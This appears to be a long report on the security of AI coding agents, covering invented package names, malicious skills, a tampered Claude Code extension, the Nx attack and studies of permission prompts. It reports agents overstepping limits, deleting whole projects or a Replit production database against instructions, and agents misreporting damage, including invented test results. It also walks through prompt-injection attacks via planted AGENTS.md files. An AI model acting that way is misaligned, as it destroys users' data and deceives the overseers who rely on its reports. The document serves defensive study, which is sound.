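In slopsquatting, an attacker prompts a language model for code, collects the names of nonexistent packages in the output, and publishes malware under one of those names.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names, using 576,000 samples of generated code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

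Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates of invented package names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had improved to 4.8%. All five models invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript. They also invented 104 of the same names, so a single malicious package with one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

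An earlier version of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher. It used old package lists, and it counted some correct code as wrong because a Python package can have different names for installation and import. For the corrected version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries in November 2026.

The check also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had appeared in a registry within about six months. One was a package containing malware that the registry later removed, one was an empty placeholder, one was an empty package, and nobody inspected the contents of the other 22. Churilov's list of the names that all five models shared had been public by accident for those six months, which made no detectable difference.

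These figures allow a rough estimate of p for one kind of material. Suppose a task adds one package that the model names from memory, and 4% of such names are invented. If every newly registered name were malicious, about 1 task in 2,300 would add a malicious package. If only the one known case were malicious, the rate would be about 1 in 57,000. The break-even value in the worked example, 1 in 15,000, lies between the two, so we can't tell from these data whether the risk is worth taking.

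The estimate treats all invented names as equally common, but an attacker would choose the ones that models repeat most. It also leaves out names that attackers registered before the test, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries had removed.

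Churilov tested models that answered from memory. A coding agent can look a package up first, and if it tries to install one that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent can correct itself. This prevents most of the nuisance caused by invented names, but it gives little protection against an attacker who has registered one, because the package then exists and the lookup succeeds. Agents therefore have to check more than whether a package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an agent that also examines a package's metadata, asks the model to try again if a name looks invented, and eventually passes the task to another model. Jha and colleagues recommend that agents assess a package's age, origin and reputation before installing it.

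### From a share of listings to a risk per task

A marketplace can contain many malicious skills that hardly anyone installs. If 10 of 1,000 skills are malicious and get 5 installations each, while the others get 500 each, malicious skills make up 1% of listings but only about 0.01% of installations. If one malicious skill becomes popular, the malicious share of installations can instead exceed the malicious share of listings.

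The number of malicious listings also depends on how often attackers upload copies. One group was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills and inflated their download counts. A thousand copies make a marketplace look much worse than one does, though they may not reach many more people.

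Popularity is a poor guide to whether a skill is safe. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 2.0% of the most downloaded group of skills on ClawHub and 4.6% of the least downloaded group. They found no such pattern on the other marketplace, where popularity was measured by GitHub stars.

Scans also miss packages, skills and plugins that are no longer available. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those first found, because their repositories no longer existed. Marketplaces remove malicious skills more often than harmless ones, so the remaining skills may look safer than those developers could install a month earlier.

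If a developer picked ten skills at random, the chance that at least one was malicious would be 1.6% at the 0.16% rate from Liu, Chen and colleagues, and 17% at Snyk's rate of 1.9%. These are not chances per task. A malicious skill can affect every task in which the agent loads it, while a developer with ten harmless skills faces no such risk. Almost no developer therefore faces the average risk, and what a developer installs matters more than the state of the marketplace.

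### Fixed versions

Developers can set a project to use one exact version of a package so that it doesn't automatically install a later malicious release. But in Pandey and colleagues' scan, 99% of the skills that depended on other software didn't specify an exact version for at least one dependency.

Pinning a version prevents later changes only if that version contains everything that will run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetch instructions or code from elsewhere while running, so their behavior can change even if their files stay the same. One skill re-downloaded its instructions every few hours.

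A skill's source can also change owners. Some directories only link to GitHub repositories, and if a repository's owner changes their username, someone else may be able to register the old one and put new files at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories vulnerable to this, containing 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. They reserved the names to protect users and recommended that directories host the files themselves, as ClawHub does. Developers can get similar protection by keeping a local copy.

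Keeping a package at a fixed version also holds back security fixes, so someone has to review and install updates. It also does not protect against a package that was malicious from the start. Jha and colleagues note that the same is true of inventories of a project's components and of tools that compare them with lists of known flaws, because a newly registered malicious package may not be on any list yet.

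### Waiting periods and approved lists

A waiting period is meant to cover that gap. The developer or the package manager refuses any release younger than a set age, such as a week, in the hope that somebody else finds the malware first. This depends on how quickly others inspect the release and how quickly the registry removes malware. At least eight of the malicious skills that Snyk had confirmed were still available when it published its results. Attackers can also wait. ClawHub required publishers' accounts to be at least a week old, and the twelve accounts in the campaign met that condition. A waiting period probably helps most with popular packages, where people notice a bad release quickly, and least with an obscure name that only a language model would suggest. It also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

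With an approved list, the agent may install only what someone has already accepted. This handles invented package names better than checking whether they exist in the registry, because a name that an attacker has just registered will pass that check but won't be on the list. Registries also block certain names. Churilov reported more than 100 invented names to PyPI, the main Python registry, whose rules left only 41 of them open to registration.

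A list of approved packages reduces productivity because an agent working overnight has to stop, or find another way, whenever it needs a package that isn't on the list. This will be rare for a team that uses the same few dozen packages in every project, but it could happen in most sessions for someone trying out unfamiliar tools. A person who adds every requested package without checking it gains nothing from the list. The list should also specify versions, because approving a package name doesn't protect against a later malicious release.

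### Reading a skill before importing it

Most skills are short enough to check by hand. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in only 12% to 16% of skills on skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, so checking one usually means reading text. On ClawHub, 44% of skills had scripts. Most of the problems in the confirmed malicious skills were in the written instructions, so a careful reader has a fair chance of spotting them.

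Reading the description on the marketplace page is not enough, because 73% of the 157 confirmed skills did something that nobody could have inferred from their public descriptions. Opening the files as plain text also helps, because some instructions are in comments or invisible characters that a formatted page does not display.

A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without asking. In at least one major agent, this list removes permission prompts but doesn't stop the skill from using other tools, so it is easy to misread as a restriction. Only 13% of the skills that Pandey and colleagues could check had such a list, and 59% of the lists left out something the skill was able to do.

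Developers can ask an agent to inspect a skill for them. The most accurate detector overall in the test by Yang, Ying and colleagues was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through an inspection. With the model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. The researchers let the agent read and search files but turned off web access and the ability to run code, a sensible precaution because a skill may contain instructions aimed at the agent inspecting it. The detectors in the test missed some malicious skills because they found the harmful behavior but rated it as minor or dismissed it. A developer should therefore read the agent's findings as well as its verdict, and then keep the exact copy that the agent inspected, since the next update could contain something else.

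## Reported attacks and accidents

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace delivered a tampered update to the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The extension lets developers use Anthropic's agent inside their editor. Readers can compare this case with others by asking what the victim trusted, what access the attack or accident used, what harm has been confirmed, and which safeguard would have mattered.

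### The tampered Claude Code extension

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, the tampered extension was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. These users trusted a well-known name in their editor's marketplace. They did not have to install anything, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news report by the anoni.net community.

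The attack used the access that every extension has. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that an extension can reach local files, source code and developer tools as soon as it loads. Hall works for Phorion, the security company that found the backdoor. The malicious code ran before the developer had opened Claude Code or typed a request.

The code sent the attacker the computer's name, the username, the developer's Git email address, the public IP address and the names of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Developers often keep keys in these variables, but the code took only the variables' names, which can show that a machine holds a key for a particular cloud service without exposing the key. It also tried to install a backdoor by adding the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys accepted for login, turning on the remote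 login service and keeping a connection open to the attacker's server.

The backdoor usually failed because switching on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension did not have on most machines. Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to those machines. Hall is less reassuring about Macs whose owners had already turned on remote login, because the attack did not need to switch it on. Developers probably turn on remote login more often than other people do, so the backdoor may have failed less often on their computers than on average.

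The confirmed harm is a leak of details about each machine, plus an unauthorized key and a startup script that remain after the extension is uninstalled. Cursor had the hosting provider take the attacker's server offline, and told affected users to clean their machines and replace any credentials the machines could reach. The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on the number of people who received the extension, not a count of the machines the attacker could have entered.

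The attack came through the tool itself and did not rely on deceiving a model, so a model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference. In the earlier formula, s was 1 for anyone whose editor loaded the extension. Permission prompts and automated review could not help either, because the code ran without the agent proposing any action. A developer who approved every command by hand was as exposed as one who used bypass mode. Because this risk comes from having the tool installed, a developer who is deciding only how freely the agent should act can leave it out of the comparison.

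### How the attacker reached the marketplace

In *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, Cursor traced the attack to records of its users' agent sessions:

1. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks, a company it used to train and run models. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding agent sessions, most of them from 2025.
2. A small number of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor used.
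3. Those services held old source code, customer support messages and more credentials, including some that users had sent to Cursor's support team.
4. With a stolen credential, the attacker placed the tampered extension on the marketplace's cache, a store of ready copies from which it serves downloads.

A vendor may keep the contents of a file that an agent opened long after the session ends. Cursor had permission to train models on these records because the users had not turned on Privacy Mode. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, but an attacker needs only a few working credentials to get further. Here they led to a marketplace that served thousands of machines. A developer who estimates L, the loss from a successful attack, should therefore count secrets that an agent has already read as well as those still on the machine.

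Privacy Mode would have kept a developer's sessions out of the stolen records, but it would not have stopped the tampered extension. Cursor could have stopped the attack earlier by removing credentials from the records before sharing them, or by restricting its keys to use from expected locations. It has since extended such restrictions where its service providers allow them, and now scans its repositories for secrets.

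Some early accounts of the incident were wrong or incomplete. Phorion's chief technology officer said that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on the marketplace, and an independent researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". Cursor later found that the attacker had put the files directly on the cache and that Anthropic had not published them. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, and the company added 2.1.312 the next day. A team that searched only for 2.1.313 could have missed the other version. Cursor remains the main source on its own failure, although it hired outside forensic experts to help investigate.

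### Would a waiting period have helped?

*An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026) compares safeguards that a team could have used. An approved list would have failed because the tampered copy carried the genuine extension's identifier. Heaton, a technology consultant, recommends a waiting period instead. A team's administrator can set one in Cursor, but it is off by default. Heaton argues that a wait of more than about 12 hours would have kept the bad versions out, because Cursor had removed them by then. Allowing only a fixed version of the extension would also have worked.

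Heaton wrote this two days before Cursor published its findings about the cache, which make the argument less certain. If the attacker replaced stored copies of versions that Anthropic had already released, an editor might count a version's age from the genuine release and accept a tampered file as old enough. A delay of several days would probably still have helped, because the affected versions seem to have been recent. Anthropic reportedly released 2.1.314 within hours of the attack.

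Pinning the version has a similar weakness. A team that had pinned an older version would have been safe, but a team that had pinned 2.1.313 could have downloaded the tampered file under that number. The editor can detect a swapped file only by comparing it with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, that comes from a source the attacker does not control.

### The Nx compromise

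In August 2025, attackers obtained a token for publishing Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, and released malicious versions of its packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The attack also misused the victims' own AI agents. A script that ran during installation collected passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets and uploaded them to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

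The script also looked for AI tools on the machine, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off and asked it to search the disk for valuable files. The victims had trusted a package from a reputable project. The script already had the same access as the person who installed the package, so the AI tool gave it no extra rights, but the attackers did not have to write their own search program for every kind of machine.

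This attack is confirmed to have made working credentials public, and attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to expose victims' private repositories. A developer who always kept prompts on could still have been a victim, because the script chose the settings when it started the agent. An administrator's rule forbidding bypass mode could have blocked that use of the agent, but the rest of the script would still have run.

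The registry removed the malicious versions within hours, so a one-day waiting period would have protected most people. Blocking installation scripts would also have stopped the theft, though it breaks some packages that need them. Keeping publishing rights and production credentials off the machine would have reduced the loss even if both safeguards had failed.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

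A case published on October 22, 2026 depended on misleading a model. The security company Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. According to the anoni.net report, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious package.

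Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there with the agent. Websites can save a file to that folder without a click from the user. Each behavior is reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger place instructions where the agent will treat them as the user's. The researchers did not know how this particular file had arrived.

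Forever Security's product blocked the package before it was installed, and npm later removed the package. The case therefore confirms that someone attempted the attack on a real computer, but not that it harmed anyone. Forever Security also has a commercial interest in the story because it sells the product.

When the researchers reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, Codex ran the program the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in. Liu and colleagues measured similarly high success rates for instruction files in 2025. The 90% figure applies only once the file is on the developer's machine and the developer has started Codex in the folder that contains it. If 1 developer in 1,000 received such a file and 1 in 20 of those started Codex in that folder, about 45 developers in a million would run the attacker's program. Both proportions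 are invented for illustration, and nobody has published real ones.

The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code. In about half of their tests, the agent changed its settings and redirected its connection to their server, which exposed the login token for the user's account. This was a demonstration, and they never found the file on a customer's computer.

The simplest safeguard is to run agents only in dedicated project folders. Requiring approval for package installations and changes to the agent's own settings would give the developer another chance to stop the attack. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. That seems too generous, because an agent could ask the user to confirm trust again when a new instruction file appears in a previously trusted folder.

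### Flaws without known victims

Researchers also find and disclose flaws in coding tools before anyone is known to have exploited them. These disclosures show that an attack was possible, but they are not evidence that one happened.

GitLab's database of security flaws includes one in Claude Code that could expose a user's API key, which gives access to the model at the user's expense. A malicious repository could include a settings file that redirected Claude Code's connection to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent requests to that server, possibly including the key, before asking whether the user trusted the repository, so the key could leak even if the user then said no.

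Anthropic fixed this flaw in January 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patched remote code execution and API theft flaws in Claude Code*. It had fixed two related flaws in September and October 2025. One of those let an attacker inject code through hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. Anthropic fixed all three before the researchers disclosed them publicly.

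The January fix left at least one other way to redirect Claude Code's connection to someone else's server. In Forever Security's October tests, the model changed the settings itself because it was following an instruction file.

Automatic updates delivered the January fix to developers, just as they had delivered the tampered extension in October. Suppose that delaying updates by one day spares a developer one malicious release every 20 years, or 0.05 a year, and postpones ten security fixes a year. If a successful attack does the same harm either way, a rough calculation suggests the delay is worthwhile when the chance of a successful attack through each unfixed flaw during the extra day is below 0.05 ÷ 10, or 0.5%.

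These numbers are illustrative. The chance is probably low when a vendor fixes a flaw before announcing it, and much higher when attackers are already using the flaw.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Accidents are documented differently from attacks because the victim is often at the computer and can describe what happened. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could cause them to do so. "YOLO" is a common nickname for bypass mode. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents. Of these reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

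The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm. The rest, nearly half of the collection, document no actual victim and include 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

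Claude Code appears in 97 reports, Codex in 61 and Cursor in 37. These counts can't be used to rank the products by safety, because a product will have more reports if it has more users or if its users complain on GitHub instead of in private support messages.

Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's review of the agent's actions. A report can involve several causes, so the counts overlap.

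| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any cause in the model** | 168 | 58% |
| Action that did not match the user's intent | 130 | 45% |
| Instruction not followed | 56 | 19% |
| Prompt injection | 21 | 7% |
| **Any cause in the harness** | 218 | 75% |
| Failed restriction or command filter | 147 | 51% |
| Access rules too rigid for the task | 130 | 45% |
| **Any cause in the user's review** | 105 | 36% |
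| Automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| Approval request that did not show the effect | 31 | 11% |

In many of its mistakes, the model went beyond the task it was given. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Another searched the user's entire home directory for a file that was supposed to be in the project. Small technical errors could be just as destructive. In one case, a misplaced quotation mark caused a command to wipe a whole drive.

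In 28 reports, the agent lost an instruction when the harness shortened a long session, which Anthropic warns can happen. Even a more capable model cannot follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. In 38 reports, the instruction was still in the context and the model ignored it.

The harness contributed to the incident in three quarters of the reports, more than either the model or the user. Some harnesses restricted their own tools for reading and editing files but did not apply the same restrictions to shell commands. Others evaluated a command by its text, although the same command can have different effects on different machines. Strict rules also caused problems because people turned them off. A Cursor user disabled the deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

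### The role of review in 105 reports

Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval request gave too little information. For example, a prompt may show only that the agent wants to run a setup script when the harmful part is inside the script, so the user has no practical way to judge the action before approving it. A few reports involved both problems.

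The 80 reports do not show that a prompt would have prevented the damage in each case. The damage would still have occurred if the prompt had been uninformative or the user had been approving everything. The reports also do not show that prompts are useless, because a user who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to report it publicly.

The wider results support safeguards that work after a mistake. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, recovery was easy in 31%, such as by restoring files from Git, the standard tool for recording versions of a project, and took substantial effort in 29%. The remaining 40% involved permanent loss, total in 23% of cases and partial in 17%. The damage, D in the earlier formula for accidents, therefore depends heavily on what the developer did before the session began.

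Committing work to Git before starting an agent takes little effort but gives only partial protection. In 42% of the harmful or demonstrated cases, the effects reached beyond the project, to system files, personal documents or secrets. Git does not track those files, and it normally leaves out project files the user has told it to ignore. The agent can also delete the Git history, which is stored in an ordinary folder. Deleted files can be restored from a backup that the agent cannot reach, but leaked credentials have to be replaced.

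Zhong and colleagues propose that the file system should hold back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and ask the user's permission before the agent reads sensitive files. The user could then review what had changed instead of guessing what a command would do. This would address both review problems for files, but a change to a remote database would need its own protection.

Developers also cannot rely on the agent to report the damage. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, it acknowledged the harm in 21%, continued as though nothing had gone wrong in 68%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

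### A deleted production database

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, an online service for building and running software, deleted the live database of a project run by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission and relied on that instruction to protect the data, but the agent still had access to change the live database.

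The agent then said that the deleted data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The confirmed harm was therefore a temporary loss of live data and the time spent finding and repairing it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent even though a working copy existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This addresses the cause more directly than another instruction would have, because an agent confined to a test database cannot delete customers' records even if it ignores a request to stop.

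Similar accidents also happen at the companies that build the models. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a route to harm exists. The Cursor incident shows that an official extension can carry a backdoor, so a developer can include extensions in a threat model without waiting for a second example. Estimating how often this happens also requires knowing how many sessions pass without trouble and how much harm goes unreported.

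Unreported harm can distort comparisons between attacks and accidents. Of the 290 reports, 21 involve prompt injection and 130 involve an action that the user did not intend. Accidents are not necessarily about six times as common as attacks, because developers will notice if their home directory disappears but may not notice if a key leaks. If 100 accidents and 100 thefts occurred, and people reported 20% of the accidents and 2% of the thefts, the public record would contain ten times as many accidents as thefts.

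Zhong and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. In cases where the researchers could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, users noticed it immediately in 83% and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, the affected user never noticed, and the cases became public only because security researchers described them.

The missing count of uneventful sessions makes it equally hard to judge a mode of use. If c is the share of harmful sessions that ran without prompts and e is the share of all sessions that did, the risk of a session without prompts relative to other sessions is

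R = [c / (1 − c)] ÷ [e / (1 − e)]

Automatic approval appears in 80 of the 290 reports, so c is 28%. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. With these figures, the formula gives an R of about 1.1. Taken at face value, this would mean that turning off approval prompts hardly matters.

That conclusion would be wrong because the figures are not comparable. The 290 reports cover many products and include flaws that harmed nobody, while the 25% comes from a single product at a later date. Many reports may also omit which mode the user had chosen. If 130 of them did, c would be 80 out of 160, or 50%, and R would rise to 3, so the same public record is compatible with both a negligible effect and a threefold increase in risk.

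Vendors are in the best position to compare incident rates between modes, since they can count the sessions in each. Developers could make the comparison themselves if vendors published those counts with the number of confirmed incidents in each mode over the same period. A fair comparison would also have to account for what the agent was doing and what it could reach, because people may choose bypass mode for different tasks or on better-protected machines.

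## Whether developers notice dangerous requests

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the developer recognizes a dangerous request and refuses it. Researchers can measure how often that happens by showing many people a dangerous request and counting the refusals.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran the largest such experiment and published it in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

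Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Allowing for chance, the rate for similar testers is probably between 12% and 16%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

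In the earlier worked example, an unsupervised agent caused an expected loss of $6,000 a month, and supervising it took $4,000 worth of time. A supervisor who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions prevents $816 of that loss, and one who catches 5% prevents $300, both far less than the cost of supervision.

Real developers may notice dangerous requests more often than the testers did. They have their own files and their employer's systems to lose, and they know their projects well enough to find a command odd. The testers were paid to finish a task in which nothing they approved could hurt them. But real developers may also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and because real attackers can disguise a command that these prompts showed openly.

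Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, but some attacks need several approvals. If an attack needed three, and a developer had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each, the chance of stopping it would be 1 − 0.864³, or about 35%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a developer who doesn't read the first prompt is unlikely to read the third.

The decline over a session is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic did not say how many testers had seen 50 prompts, or whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who saw the command late may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. The company had an interest in the outcome, since a poor result for human reviewers supported the product change it was announcing.

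An academic study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), found similar inattention in a different kind of test. Its 303 participants did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent, for example, recommended a malicious Python package. When participants got only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical professionals did no better than other people in the coding tasks. Because participants were judging an agent's work rather than approving commands, these results don't confirm the 13.6%, but they make it less surprising.

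### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its August post put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them. That may be true, but the rate alone can't establish it, because most requests are safe and deserve approval.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful developer rejects all ten, along with 290 safe requests for ordinary reasons such as preferring another approach, and approves the other 9,700, or 97.0%. A careless developer rejects the same 290 safe requests but only one of the dangerous ones, and approves 97.1%. The approval rates are almost identical, even though the careless developer approves nine more dangerous requests.

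The approval rate would be more informative if dangerous requests were common. If they made up 10% of the total, a developer who refused only 3% of all requests would be approving at least 70% of the dangerous ones. Nobody has published the actual share of requests that are dangerous.

When the agent describes its plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. The comparison has the same weakness as the approval rate, since a plan contains many choices a developer may dislike, while a request to run the tests contains almost none. It does show that people who approve nearly every command are willing to reject proposals about the work itself.

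People's settings are better evidence that they find prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, although it looks narrower, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

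Usage figures support the same conclusion. About 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. This doesn't prove that these users were careless, since some may have been working on isolated machines.

Some people who stop approving individual actions instead watch the agent's progress and stop it when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often. This kind of supervision works better for catching mistakes in a long task than for stopping a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone reacts.

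### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules could in principle reduce fatigue without taking away users' control, because they don't have to make the same decision twice. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending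 or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Model review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the 13 seconds saved could be due to chance. The difference between the group with rules and the group with model review was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

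The rules gave little protection mainly because most left the decision for later: participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 had run under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without further effort, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones.

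People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. This difference is harder to explain. Overconfidence isn't an obvious cause, because people with rules did not report feeling more in control than the other participants. The two percentages also cover different sets of requests, since people with rules saw only the kinds of action they had asked to see.

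Yan's participants were not developers, and the assistant couldn't spend their money or access their data. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The main lesson for coding is that an "ask" rule, though it sounds cautious, doesn't protect developers who then approve the request. Broad standing rules in Claude Code create the opposite problem by settling too many decisions in advance. A useful rule for an agent would be firm and narrow, such as never pushing to the main branch or always allowing one particular test command.

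People who were asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those were for overreaching actions. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, which a shell command rarely does.

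### Why a prompt tells developers so little

As in some of the reported accidents, a prompt may show a command but not its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes the same standard command in two projects to remove old build files and recompile a program. The command can be safe in one project and harmful in the other, because what it deletes depends on instructions in a project file that the prompt doesn't show. A developer could open the file and check, but doing so for every prompt would take up much of the time the agent saves.

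Sometimes a developer can't recognize a dangerous request without knowing what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by an injected instruction, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

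The researchers tested four designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work, and six of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
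| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information, but they also took longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. Arranging the facts by consequence may have helped further, although the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A developer who sees one dangerous request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

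Using the better prompts for everything would also take a lot of time. A developer who answers 60 prompts a day would spend 33 minutes on them at 33.2 seconds each, compared with 16 minutes for the short description. The display can warn about a consequence only if the software behind it has detected one, and in a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2% of the violations.

Reviews of permission systems suggest that few products offer anything between constant interruption and very little control. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. They note that a request to reorganize a program's login code can lead to dozens of prompts. Choosing "always allow" stops the prompts but permanently widens what the agent may do, and only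 two of the 21 products had any way to narrow that permission again.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and reviewed 21 research proposals. The commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and a model that approved actions with little explanation. Some settings were also misleading. In the Claude chatbot, an action marked "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead because a model had inferred the user's consent. A developer who relies on such a setting may wrongly believe that a person is checking actions.

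People also disagree about what counts as risky, so better information would not settle every case. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some approvals that a researcher counts as mistakes may therefore be reasonable differences in judgment, though this doesn't excuse approving the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

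### The case for asking people less often

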